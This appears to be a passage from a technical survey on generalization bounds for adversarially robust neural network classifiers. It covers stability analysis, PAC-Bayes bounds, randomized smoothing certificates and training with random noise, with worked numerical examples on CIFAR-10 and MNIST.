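In the Gaussian model, the additional examples don't need labels. A classifier learned from one labelled example classifies well over 99% of inputs correctly, so it can label the rest. Averaging with these labels recovers θ almost as well as averaging with the true ones. Real images are more complicated, but this gives one reason why unlabelled data could help where other remedies did not.

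### Networks that fit noisy labels

Another line of work connects the gap to how fast a function must change to fit its training data. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness applies to functions that fit noisy labels with training error below the noise level. For certain data distributions, such a function can have a small Lipschitz constant only if the model has many more than nd parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the input dimension. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to the robust generalization gap.

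More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a lower bound on the gap. They use the squared loss, (f(x) − y)², with labels between −1 and 1. Let v be the variance of the label noise, which is the part of y that nobody can predict from x. If f has Lipschitz constant L and ordinary training loss R̂(f), then

R_ε(f) − R̂_ε(f) ≥ v − ( √R̂(f) + Lε )²

The proof starts from the fact that no function can have an expected loss below v on new data, with or without an adversary. On the training data, a perturbation of size ε changes the output by at most Lε, so the robust training loss is at most the squared term.

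For example, suppose that labels are 1 or −1 and 10% of them are flipped at random, so the noise variance is 0.36. A function that fits every training label exactly has a robust gap of at least 0.36 − (Lε)². This bound is 0.27 if Lε = 0.3 and is uninformative once Lε reaches 0.6.

This lower bound is strongest at ε = 0, where it describes ordinary overfitting to noise, and weakens as the radius grows. It therefore cannot explain why robust gaps are so much larger than ordinary ones, although it does prove that smooth functions that memorize noisy labels have a robust gap. It also requires substantial label noise.

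More and colleagues then reason from the gap back to L. If the gap is large, the robust losses must have a large Rademacher complexity, so L must also be large. For the whole class of Lipschitz functions, they find that L must grow at least like n^(1/d), the same rate as without an adversary. With 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the requirement is very mild unless the constants are large. When they restrict the class to functions with small robust losses, the bound on L does depend on the radius. They have not yet tested these results experimentally.

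### What happens when one training example changes

None of these results explains why robust test error gets worse *during* training. Explaining that requires a complexity term that depends on the training algorithm.

An algorithm is uniformly stable with constant s if replacing any one training example changes the trained network's expected loss on any given input by at most s. The expected generalization gap is then also at most s. This follows from replacing a training example z with a new example z′ from the same distribution. By symmetry, the original network's expected loss on z′ equals the expected loss on z of a network trained with z′ in place of z. By stability, this is within s of the original network's loss on z, which is a training loss. The same argument works for the robust loss.

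The difficulty is to find s. One way is to compare two runs of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each randomly chosen example. The runs make the same random choices, but their training sets differ in one example. Suppose the loss is smooth, which means that its gradients at two weight vectors differ by at most β times the distance between the vectors. When both runs use the same example with step size α, the distance between their weights grows by a factor of at most 1 + αβ. The runs are identical until they reach the example that differs. Each step uses that example with probability 1/n, and using it adds at most 2αL to the distance, where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the weights. The resulting bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

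This argument fails for the robust loss because that loss contains a maximum. For a linear classifier with a single weight w, the adversary lowers the margin by ε|w|, and |w| has a kink at zero. If one run has w = 0.001 and the other has w = −0.001, the adversary pushes inputs in opposite directions, and the gradients of this term differ by 2ε however close the two weights are. In a deep network, two nearly identical weight vectors can also have very different worst-case perturbations.

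Xing and colleagues (2021) and *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (2022) took stability analysis to adversarial training. A common repair, which *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) also uses, is to assume approximate smoothness: the gradients differ by at most β times the distance plus a constant η. Such a constant exists if the gradient changes by at most K per unit of movement in the input. Two perturbed versions of one input are at most 2ε apart, so η = 2Kε is enough. Each step on a shared example then satisfies

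new distance ≤ (1 + αβ) × old distance + αη

*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark paper on robustness to random perturbations, derives a recursion of this form for adversarial training. Over T steps, the last term alone adds αηT to the bound on the distance. Unlike the effect of the replaced example, this addition does not shrink as n increases. It is zero when ε = 0.

The theory predicts that longer adversarial training loosens the guarantee, which roughly matches robust overfitting, but the timing matches poorly. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth makes αη ten times smaller, so the bound should grow more slowly from then on, yet this is when the robust test error starts to rise. A growing upper bound also does not prove that the generalization gap grows. The early analyses covered Lipschitz losses in general and used nothing specific to neural networks.

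*Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) decomposes the expected robust gap exactly into two parts instead of bounding it. The decomposition uses two independent samples, with a network adversarially trained on each. The first network is tested on the second sample, using the perturbations that are worst for the second network. The first part of the gap is the excess of this test loss over the first network's training loss, which is ordinary overfitting except that the data are adversarial. The second part, called the adversary shift, is the further increase in loss when the adversary chooses new perturbations against the first network, and it is never negative.

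The theorem assumes that the trained network and its adversary are at a saddle point, where neither can do better by changing alone. This assumption holds for convex losses but may fail for neural networks. The first part also measures overfitting on attacked data, so the theorem doesn't by itself prove that the robust gap exceeds the gap on clean data.

### The role of the learning rate

Xu and Zhang try to explain the timing. They treat the weights at each stage of training as a random cloud around a central point, since gradient descent on random batches never quite settles, and apply a PAC-Bayes bound to a network drawn from this cloud. One term in their bound is

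½ × the sum over directions of (curvature of the robust loss × variance of the weights)

Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction. The term is large when the weights fluctuate in directions where small movements raise the loss steeply.

The learning rate limits the curvature that training can tolerate, because long steps overshoot in sharply curved directions. In the setting of Xu and Zhang, which resembles that of Rice and colleagues, the limit is 3.8 divided by the learning rate. It is 38 at the initial learning rate of 0.1, 380 after the first cut to the rate, and 3,800 after the second.

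They estimated the curvature and the gradient noise of a CIFAR-10 network after each pass through the data, in up to 20 of the directions with the most curvature. Right after the first cut, the weights jitter much less while the curvature has hardly changed, so the term drops. The robust test error drops too. Over the next 50 passes, the largest curvature grows about fourfold and the gradient noise about twofold, and both the term and the robust test error rise again. With ordinary training, the curvature and the gradient noise fall almost to zero after the second cut.

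In their formula for weights in a steady state, the noise matters more than the curvature. Greater curvature also confines the weights more tightly, and well below the limit these two effects of curvature cancel, leaving a term proportional to the learning rate times the gradient noise.

Adversarial weight perturbation, a method that penalizes sharp curvature, controlled the term better in their experiments and narrowed the robust gap, though it fitted the training data less well. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, since the penalty also changes training in other ways.

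The analysis assumes that the cloud is Gaussian and that the loss is roughly quadratic across it. The plotted estimates also leave out the training loss, the error of the quadratic approximation and the constant terms of the bound. The estimates help diagnose why the gap changes during training, but they do not give a guaranteed upper bound on the robust risk.

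## Bounds for randomly drawn networks, computed with robustness certificates

Uniform bounds for deep networks are vacuous even without an adversary. PAC-Bayes bounds have done better on ordinary error, and they also apply to the robust loss with the same complexity term. Randomized smoothing makes the empirical term of the bound computable by providing a robustness certificate for each training example. The resulting guarantee covers a smoothed network with randomly drawn weights, which people don't usually deploy.

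### The PAC-Bayes bound

The learner fixes the prior, a probability distribution Q₀ over networks, before seeing the sample. The prior might give every weight an independent normal distribution around its random starting value. After seeing the sample, the learner chooses the posterior, another distribution Q over networks, usually by training the mean and variance of each weight. The classifier is a network drawn at random from Q, so its risk R(Q) and empirical risk R̂(Q) are averages over the draw as well as over examples.

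The complexity term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior:

KL(Q‖Q₀) = E[ ln( Q(f) / Q₀(f) ) ], with f drawn from Q

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal, and it grows as Q puts more probability on networks that are rare under Q₀. If Q adds independent normal noise of standard deviation s to each weight in w, and Q₀ does the same to w₀, the divergence is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2s²). A divergence of 1,000 then corresponds to a distance of about 45s between w and w₀, regardless of the number of weights.

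The bound also uses the divergence between two coins that land on "wrong" with probabilities p and q:

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, start from a theorem by Langford and Seeger that Maurer later sharpened. For any loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

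R(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( R̂(Q), K ), where K = ( KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

Here kl⁻¹(p, K) is the largest q for which kl(p‖q) ≤ K. It has no explicit formula, but Newton's method finds it quickly. A simpler but weaker bound is R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √(K/2).

### Why the robust loss fits

The proof has four steps:

1. Take one network f, fixed before the draw of the sample. The average of exp( n × kl(R̂(f)‖R(f)) ) over all possible samples is at most 2√n.
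2. Average this over networks drawn from Q₀. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the limit is still 2√n. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample we actually draw gives a Q₀-average of at most 2√n/δ.
3. Pass from Q₀ to Q. For any function φ of the network, its average under Q is at most KL(Q‖Q₀) plus the logarithm of the Q₀-average of exp(φ). With φ = n × kl(R̂(f)‖R(f)), the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ).
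4. The function kl is convex, so kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) is at most the average of kl(R̂(f)‖R(f)) under Q. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

Only the first step of the proof uses the loss, and it requires only that the loss values be independent and lie between 0 and 1. The robust 0-1 loss meets this condition, so the theorem also holds with R_ε(Q) and R̂_ε(Q) in place of the ordinary risks. The adversary here chooses the perturbation after the network is drawn, which makes it stronger than an adversary that must choose before the draw.

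The divergence compares two distributions over weights and does not depend on the inputs, the loss or the perturbation radius. For a given prior and posterior, K is therefore the same with and without an adversary. In this sense, premise 2 of the transfer argument holds automatically.

The effect of K on the bound does depend on the sample loss. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, the theorem gives these bounds:

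| Divergence | Bound if the sample loss is 5% | Bound if the sample loss is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.6% | 50.0% |
| 4,000 | 18.5% | 59.9% |
| 10,000 | 30.0% | 70.6% |

A divergence of 1,000 adds less than 6 percentage points to a sample loss of 5% but 10 points to a sample loss of 40%. Robust sample losses are usually higher than ordinary ones, so the same divergence tends to add more to them.

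This form of the bound stays below 100% whenever the sample loss is below 100%, because kl(p‖q) goes to infinity as q approaches 1. Being below 100% is therefore a very weak test. A fairer standard is a classifier that always gives the same answer, which has a robust risk of 90% at every radius for ten equally common classes. With a sample loss of 40% and a divergence of 50,000, the bound is 93.6%, which is above that 90%.

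### Why robust training may need a larger divergence

The theorem treats both losses alike for the same posterior, but achieving a low robust loss may require a different posterior. Its mean may lie further from the prior, because adversarial training tends to produce larger weights, and it may need less noise. If a network stays robust only when the weight noise is half as large, the divergence quadruples. In the table above, increasing the divergence from 1,000 to 4,000 raises the bound from 50% to 60%.

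Random noise in the weights helps the adversary because it makes the weight vector longer on average. Against a linear classifier with weights w, an adversary with an ℓ2 radius of ε lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₂. If 3,072 weights form a vector of length 1 and each weight receives noise of standard deviation 0.03, the noisy vector has a length of about √(1 + 3,072 × 0.0009) ≈ 1.94. The attack then lowers the margin by almost twice as much, while the average margin on the clean input is unchanged. Mustafa and colleagues prove a general version of this effect for linear classifiers and give it as a reason to combine PAC-Bayes bounds with smoothing.

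### From a random network back to a fixed one

Most people deploy one fixed network and want a guarantee for it. A PAC-Bayes bound can provide that guarantee if small changes to the weights barely affect the margins.

Let f be the fixed network, and let its robust margin at an input be the smallest margin in the ball around that input. We call random noise added to the weights harmless if it changes the robust margin by less than γ/2 at every possible input. Suppose that at least half of all noise draws are harmless.

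If the adversary can fool f at some input, the robust margin of f there is at most 0, so any network with harmless noise has a robust margin below γ/2 there. The robust risk of f is thus at most the share of new inputs on which the noisy networks have a robust margin of at most γ/2. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds this share by the same share on the sample plus a complexity term. On the sample, wherever a harmlessly perturbed network has a robust margin of at most γ/2, f has one below γ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

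R_ε(f) ≤ (share of the sample where f has robust margin at most γ) + 4 √( (KL + ln(6n/δ)) / (n − 1) )

where KL is the divergence of the noisy weights from the prior. Discarding the harmful draws can roughly double this divergence, and the constants allow for that. The noise appears only in the proof, and nobody has to add any to the deployed network.

#### The spectral-norm theorem

The remaining problem is to find out how much noise is harmless. Neyshabur and colleagues had solved it for ordinary margins. If the noise matrix in each layer is small compared with the layer's weight matrix, the margin at x changes by at most a constant times

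‖x‖ × (product of the layers' spectral norms) × (sum over layers of the noise's spectral norm divided by the layer's)

When there is an adversary, changing the weights also changes the worst input. Farnia and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that the norm of the loss gradient never falls below some κ > 0 near the data. Their bound goes to infinity as κ goes to 0, and it covers only particular attacks.

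Xiao and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on spectral norms, needed no such assumption. They compare robust margins directly, since taking a minimum over the ball does not increase differences. Inputs in the ball have length at most B + ε, where B is the largest length of a clean input, so the limit on the change in the margin holds with B + ε in place of ‖x‖. For a network with l layers of at most h units each, the theorem bounds R_ε(f) by the share of the sample with robust margin at most γ plus a constant times

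√( ( (B + ε)² l² h ln(lh) Φ + ln(ln/δ) ) / (γ² n) )

In the last logarithm, ln/δ means l × n / δ. The network's spectral complexity, Φ, is the product of the layers' squared spectral norms multiplied by the sum over layers of the squared ratio of Frobenius norm to spectral norm. Setting ε = 0 recovers the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues.

The theorem also covers perturbation sets that are not norm balls, with B + ε replaced by the largest length any perturbed input can have. For ℓ∞ perturbations of d-dimensional inputs, B and ε are measured in the ℓ∞ norm and B + ε becomes √d(B + ε).

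The formula barely changes, but the values do. For VGG-19 networks, Xiao and colleagues computed these bounds on the generalization gap, where anything above 1 is vacuous:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, ordinary training | 1.33 × 10⁴ | 1.34 × 10⁹ | 3.41 × 10¹¹ |
| Robust loss, adversarial training | 3.23 × 10⁴ | 5.97 × 10¹⁰ | 1.66 × 10¹³ |

On CIFAR-10 the robust bound is about 45 times the ordinary one. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the larger spectral complexity of adversarially trained networks. They suggest that this complexity, divided by the margin, may also explain the difference between the actual gaps. But the bounds are many thousands of times larger than the actual gaps, so they are weak evidence for any explanation.

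The bounds are so large because the noise must be harmless at every possible input, which the proof ensures with a worst-case estimate. For a network of three layers with at most 100 units each, spectral norms of 1, inputs of length 28 and a required margin of 10, the proof allows noise of only about 0.0001 per weight. If the squared weights sum to 100 and the prior has mean zero, the divergence is about 4.4 billion. With 50,000 examples, the complexity term is then about 1,200, or 120,000%. For noise of 0.03, the divergence would be about 56,000. A learner that keeps the network random can use that much noise without any worst-case estimate, as long as the average loss stays acceptably low.

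Two papers refine the theorem. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) allows the noise in different weights to be correlated. Its bound keeps the product of spectral norms and adds terms for the correlation matrices, which the paper uses to design a penalty for adversarial training. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that classify graphs by passing information between neighbouring nodes. The adversary may change each node's features by up to ε and rewire the graph arbitrarily. The rewiring does not loosen the bound, because the normalized matrix that passes the information never increases a vector's length, whatever the graph. The paper also adapts the noise to the directions that affect the output, so the bound's leading dimension factor is the number of classes instead of the width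 of the hidden layers.

Both theorems leave a constant unspecified, so they do not give a numerical bound for a particular network. They are useful for comparing networks and designing penalties, but the values Xiao and colleagues computed are all vacuous.

### A certificate for every training example

Evaluating a PAC-Bayes bound on the robust risk also requires the robust loss on the sample, or an upper bound on it (premise 3 of the transfer argument). Randomized smoothing makes this feasible by changing the classifier.

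Let h be any classifier, and let σ be the standard deviation of normal noise added to each pixel value. The smoothed classifier g gives an input x the class that h most often gives to noisy copies of x. Let A be the set of all inputs to which h gives this class, and suppose that a noisy copy of x falls into A with probability p > 1/2.

When an adversary moves x by a distance t, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. At any point, the ratio of the new density to the old one depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of the move, and it increases in that direction. The probability of A therefore falls the most if A contains the points with the lowest ratios. These points form a half-space, whose boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x in the direction of the move. After the move, the centre of the cloud is closer to the boundary by t, so the probability of the half-space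 is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ )

For any other A with the same p, the probability is at least this large. This lower bound stays above 1/2 as long as t < σΦ⁻¹(p), so no other class can win the vote within that distance. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64 in the ℓ2 norm.

The derivation uses no property of h, so it works for networks of any depth and size. However, the guarantee covers only small ℓ∞ perturbations. For a 32 by 32 colour image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers changes of only about 3/255 in every value, while a change of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of 1.74.

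The radius is larger if the runner-up class is known to be rare. In general, the radius is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p′)), where p′ is the probability of the runner-up class. With p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.02, the radius is 0.83 instead of 0.64.

### A bound that a computer can evaluate

Mustafa and colleagues combine the two methods. Their classifier draws its weights once from the posterior Q and then smooths the resulting network over input noise. The adversary knows which weights were drawn and may change the input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε.

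They replace the robust loss of the smoothed network with a substitute loss that needs no search for the worst perturbation:

- If the certified radius at x is at least ε, the substitute loss is the ordinary 0-1 loss at x.
- If the certified radius is smaller than ε, the substitute loss is 1.

The substitute loss counts an example as an error unless the smoothed network both classifies it correctly and has a certificate for it at radius ε. The substitute loss is therefore never smaller than the robust loss.

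The substitute loss lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the network and the example, so it satisfies the conditions of the PAC-Bayes theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

R_ε(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹( average substitute loss on the sample, K )

with the same K as before. This inequality has the form that the transfer argument promised, and a computer can estimate everything on its right-hand side.

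#### Corrections for random sampling

The average substitute loss is an average over infinitely many networks, each smoothed over infinitely many noisy inputs. Mustafa and colleagues estimate it from finite samples and add corrections so that the result is still an upper bound.

For each network and image, the network's predictions on 100 noisy copies of the image determine a candidate class. Its predictions on a further 10,000 copies then give a lower confidence limit on that class's probability. If 9,000 of these 10,000 predictions match the candidate class, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.89. Using this limit instead of the observed frequency of 0.9 reduces the certified radius from 0.64 to about 0.61. An image counts as an error if the candidate class is wrong, the lower limit is at most 1/2, or the certified radius is less than ε.

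About one in a thousand confidence limits may be too high, so the theorem adds 0.1 percentage points to the estimated loss, plus a tiny term for chance variation in how many are too high.

Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the lower limit is only about 0.9993, so no certified radius can exceed about 3.2σ, which is 1.6 for σ = 0.5 and 0.8 for σ = 0.25.

The correction for the weights is larger because Mustafa and colleagues test every image on the same 300 networks drawn from the posterior. This gives only 300 independent estimates of the average loss, however many images there are. At a failure probability of 1%, the correction raises an estimate of 40% to kl⁻¹(0.40, ln(200)/300), or about 49%.

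The theorem in the paper's main text divides by the number of images instead of the number of networks, which would shrink this correction to little more than one point. The version in the appendix divides by the number of networks, as the argument requires. If the published curves follow the main-text formula, they are too low by several points wherever the loss is in the middle of its range. The true sampling error is probably small, since networks drawn from one narrow posterior tend to have similar losses, but the theorem does not use this similarity.

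The theorem and each of the two corrections have a 1% probability of failure, so the final bound holds with 97% confidence. It applies to the ideal smoothed network, which takes its vote over all possible noise. A deployed system has to estimate that vote from a limited number of noisy copies of each new input.

### Training and results

A bound on a badly chosen posterior would be valid but useless, so Mustafa and colleagues train the posterior to make the bound small. They use a normal distribution with a separate mean and variance for each weight, and they minimize an explicit upper bound on kl⁻¹:

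( √( R̂ + K/2 ) + √( K/2 ) )²

Each training step draws a set of weights and makes four noisy copies of every image. Projected gradient descent then takes 10 steps to find a perturbation that raises the loss of the averaged outputs. Training uses cross-entropy instead of the 0-1 loss, which has no useful gradient, and gives the divergence a tenth of the weight it has in the theorem. These shortcuts cannot invalidate the final bound, because the theorem holds simultaneously for every posterior, regardless of how training found it.

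They first learn the mean of the prior from part of the training data, and then use the rest to train the posterior and compute the bound. The settings were as follows:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers |
| Weights | 4.8 million | 41 million |
| Training data used for the prior | 50% | 70% |
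| Images left for the bound | 30,000 | 15,000 |

Evaluating 300 networks on 10,000 noisy copies of each of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images takes 45 billion forward passes. Training and certification together took about 30 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

Mustafa and colleagues plot the bounds against the radius but give no table of values. They describe the bounds as non-vacuous on both data sets and only slightly above the share of held-out images that the networks fail to classify with a certificate. They say these are the first non-vacuous bounds for neural networks in adversarial settings. The gap between the sample loss and the bound was not noticeably larger for the larger network, which is consistent with a complexity term that does not depend on the number of weights.

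They had expected adversarial training to lower the robust loss on the sample but widen this gap. The loss fell, but the gap hardly changed. Without the penalty on the divergence, the sample loss improved but the bounds became vacuous.

The choice of noise and training radius trades off the bounds at small radii against those at large radii. On CIFAR-10, training against stronger attacks improved the bounds at large radii but worsened them below a radius of about 0.2. Reducing the input noise from 0.5 to 0.25 improved the bounds at small radii, but they collapsed from about 0.7 onwards, close to 0.8, the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies allow at this noise level.

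Mustafa and colleagues rescale the images' pixel values to a standard deviation of 1 and do not specify whether these radii refer to the rescaled or the original values. On CIFAR-10, the original values range from 0 to 1 and have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a radius of 0.7 in rescaled units would be less than 0.2 on the original scale.

#### What smoothing contributed

To test the role of smoothing, they also trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 against attacks but without noise. The failure rate of these networks under projected gradient descent was consistently higher than the certified loss of the smoothed networks. The comparison is biased in favour of the unsmoothed networks, because an attack can only underestimate the robust loss and a certificate can only overestimate it. The evidence for smoothing is therefore fairly strong, at least for these architectures and ℓ2 perturbations.

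Networks trained without noise gave poor certificates when Mustafa and colleagues smoothed them afterwards. Such a network can classify clean images accurately but noisy ones inconsistently, which makes its p too low to certify a useful radius.

### The role of the learned prior

The theorem requires a prior that is independent of the data used in the bound. A prior learned from 35,000 images meets this condition if the bound uses only the other 15,000. Such a prior already lies close to a good network, which reduces the divergence, but the smaller sample loosens the bound. With a sample loss of 40% and a divergence of 1,000, the bound is 50% for 50,000 examples and 58% for 15,000. Learning the prior therefore tightens the bound only if the divergence shrinks considerably.

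Learning the prior made the gap much smaller on MNIST and was necessary on CIFAR-10, where the trained posterior did no better than random guessing when Mustafa and colleagues used a prior that did not depend on data.

Even with a learned prior, training on CIFAR-10 was sensitive to the prior variance and to dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Posterior training did not converge when the prior variance was above 0.015. Without dropout, the prior reached almost 0% training error, while the posterior stayed around 50%. Mustafa and colleagues suspect that the prior had overfitted its part of the data. A dropout rate of 20% gave the best bounds.

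García-Pérez and colleagues object to learned priors on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, arguing that the procedure is then equivalent to splitting the data into a training set and a test set, with PAC-Bayes as an added complication. In earlier work on ordinary error by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the posterior hardly differed from the learned prior and performed no better. If the posterior equals the prior, the divergence is zero, and the 15,000 remaining images are used only to measure the loss of a network trained on the other 35,000.

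This objection leaves the bound valid but changes what the success on CIFAR-10 shows. The certificate uses only the training set, as Mustafa and colleagues emphasize, yet much of its tightness may come from images that played little part in training the network. The robust bounds would be stronger evidence for PAC-Bayes theory if the posterior had moved well away from the prior and improved on it. The paper does not report the divergence between them, so we cannot tell how far the posterior moved.

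### Smoothed majority votes

A majority vote over the posterior avoids drawing weights at random, which is inconvenient in practice. In *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, Jin, Yi and Huang (2025) prove a bound for a vote in which each voter is a network with noisy weights that receives a noisy copy of the input. For two classes, they bound the share of new inputs for which the vote is wrong somewhere within a certified radius of the input. The bound consists of the vote's margin loss on the clean sample and a complexity term that depends on the layers' spectral norms.

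The radius differs from input to input. If the winning class has probability p and the other class p′, it is

√( −2σ² ln( 1 − (√p − √p′)² ) )

With σ = 0.5, p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.51, compared with 0.64 from the formula for ordinary smoothing.

This theorem combines a bound on ordinary error with a robustness certificate for each input. The vote's answer cannot change within an input's certified radius, so the vote is wrong somewhere within that radius exactly when it is wrong on the clean input. The theorem does not bound the robust risk at a fixed radius, because it does not show how many new inputs have a certified radius of at least, say, 0.5. If the vote is nearly tied on most inputs, most of the radii are close to zero.

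The theorem also requires the noise to be harmless in the worst case. For the three-layer network from the spectral-norm example, with images of 3,072 values, it allows noise with a standard deviation of about 0.00002. With p = 0.9, the radius is about the same size, roughly 1/200 of one step in a single pixel value.

In their experiments, Jin and colleagues choose much larger noise by checking how much accuracy the networks lose. They report that a penalty on spectral norms modestly increased the certified radii on four image data sets, including ImageNet. These results apply to particular test images and do not use the generalization bound.

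### Better bounds on ordinary error

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy computed the first non-vacuous bounds on the ordinary risk of random neural networks. García-Pérez and colleagues claim the first such bounds for neural networks on CIFAR-10. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues had already computed certificates for that data set, but with learned priors, so the claim is best read as limited to priors that do not depend on data. García-Pérez and colleagues use normal priors with randomly chosen means and train on the whole sample.

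They improve the training objective in three ways. First, they derive tighter explicit upper bounds on kl⁻¹, including

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + K + √( 2 R̂(Q) K )

Second, they show how to compute the gradient of kl⁻¹, so that training can minimize the exact bound instead of an approximation. Third, they estimate how the 0-1 loss varies with the cross-entropy during training, so that training can balance the loss against the divergence more accurately than with a weight chosen by trial and error.

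All three can in principle be used with a robust loss, because they start from a theorem that holds for any loss between 0 and 1. But the new explicit bound would help less with robust losses. With K = 0.02 and a sample loss of 5%, it gives 11.5%, close to the exact 10.6% and better than the 15% from the square-root version. At a sample loss of 40%, which is more typical of robust losses, it gives about 55%, while the square-root version matches the exact value of 50%. The exact gradient does not have this weakness.

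The third method needs more adaptation because the learner would have to estimate how the substitute loss varies with the cross-entropy on attacked images. The substitute loss jumps when a certified radius falls below ε.

Evaluation also takes much more computation with an adversary. García-Pérez and colleagues estimate the sample loss from 150,000 networks drawn from the posterior, which shrinks the correction for random weights at a loss of 40% from about nine percentage points to less than half a point. Computing an ordinary loss on one image takes one run of a network, but a smoothing certificate takes 10,000. Certifying 150,000 networks on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would therefore take 75 trillion runs, about 1,700 times as many as the settings of Mustafa and colleagues require.

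## Averaging over random perturbations instead of taking the worst

The maximum in the robust loss can enlarge the complexity term of a generalization bound, and nobody can compute it exactly for deep networks. Replacing the maximum with an average over random perturbations removes both difficulties. But the resulting bounds only apply to random noise, and a network can classify correctly under almost all random perturbations even when an adversary can fool it on every input.

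### Ordinary risk on noisy data

In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang and colleagues choose a noise distribution around each input, such as uniform noise of up to 8/255 on every pixel value. The statistically robust risk of a classifier f is

E[ ℓ(f(x′), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from D and x′ then drawn from the noise distribution around x

With the 0-1 loss, the expected loss under random perturbations is the error rate on noisy inputs. It is an ordinary risk under the distribution of noisy pairs (x′, y). Adding noise once to each of the n training inputs gives n independent draws from this distribution, so any bound on ordinary risk applies unchanged.

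The sample average is also easy to compute, since it takes one run of the network per noisy example. Wang and colleagues found that one noisy copy of each example was often accurate enough. Measuring how often noise causes an error at a single very robust input would take many more copies, because errors there are rare. However, such inputs contribute almost nothing to the overall average.

Minimizing this risk means training as usual with fresh noise added to the inputs, which practitioners already did as data augmentation. Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, described training on noisy data as a sampled estimate of the expected loss under noise. They replaced the sampling with an approximate formula for the network's average output, and reported gains comparable to those from adding 3 to 21 noisy copies of the data.

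#### Why noise adds so little complexity

For linear classifiers whose weights have a limited ℓ2 norm, the bound on the Rademacher complexity is proportional to the length of the inputs. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 on each of 3,072 values has a typical length of 1.0 and is nearly perpendicular to the image, so by Pythagoras it increases an image's length of 28 by less than 0.1%. An adversary with the same limit on each value can add about 6% to the complexity, because the attack, unlike the noise, depends on the weights.

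For neural networks, Wang and colleagues obtain a bound that grows with the logarithm of the width of the widest layer, the same rate as for ordinary risk. They contrast it with Yin and colleagues' result that the complexity of the robust loss grows at least with the square root of the input dimension. The comparison suggests, but does not prove, that robust gaps should be larger in high dimensions. One rate is in terms of width and the other in terms of input dimension, and, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a lower bound on complexity does not directly bound the generalization error. The logarithmic rate also omits the norms of the layers, which make uniform bounds vacuous for deep networks even without an adversary.

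Their experiments do show a large difference in the gaps. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 in four ways and measured accuracy on the training and test images, averaged over five runs. Noise and attacks could change each pixel value by at most about 8/255 or 25/255.

| Training method | Clean (train / test) | Noise, 8/255 | Noise, 25/255 | Attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% / 92.9% | 94.9% / 89.4% | 60.0% / 57.6% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
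| Noise, 8/255 | 98.0% / 92.2% | 98.1% / 92.4% | 79.9% / 76.0% | 0.2% / 0.2% |
| Noise, 25/255 | 93.7% / 87.9% | 94.1% / 88.1% | 95.6% / 89.9% | 3.1% / 3.0% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 96.3% / 88.1% | 96.3% / 88.1% | 94.9% / 86.1% | 67.3% / 40.1% |

The network trained with the smaller noise loses 5.7 points between training and test images under that noise, while the adversarially trained network loses 27.2 points under attack. But a small gap doesn't show that a network is robust. The noise-trained networks have almost no gap under attack only because they fail on nearly every training and test image.

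### When noise is the real threat

Many perturbations are not chosen by an adversary. Wang and colleagues give the examples of imperfect sensors in self-driving cars and differences between hospitals' scanners. They compare two hypothetical networks for diagnosing disease. The first is adversarially robust on 80% of scans, but noise often causes errors on the other 20%. The second withstands 95% of random perturbations overall but is adversarially robust on far fewer scans. If the only perturbations are random noise, the second network will probably misdiagnose fewer patients, even though its robust risk is higher. The robust loss on an input is the same whether half of all perturbations cause an error or only a billionth of them do.

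Training for average robustness is also faster. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarial training took about six times as long as training with the matching noise, and its accuracy on noisy test images was about four percentage points lower.

Noise can help further when some mistakes are much worse than others, as when a car fails to detect a pedestrian. To simulate this, Wang and colleagues trained digit classifiers with a loss that weighted the digit 8 a hundred times as heavily as the others. A network trained on noisy images had a lower loss on noisy test images than an ordinary network had on clean ones. Networks trained with heavy-tailed Cauchy noise still did reasonably well under uniform noise, so the noise model does not have to be exact.

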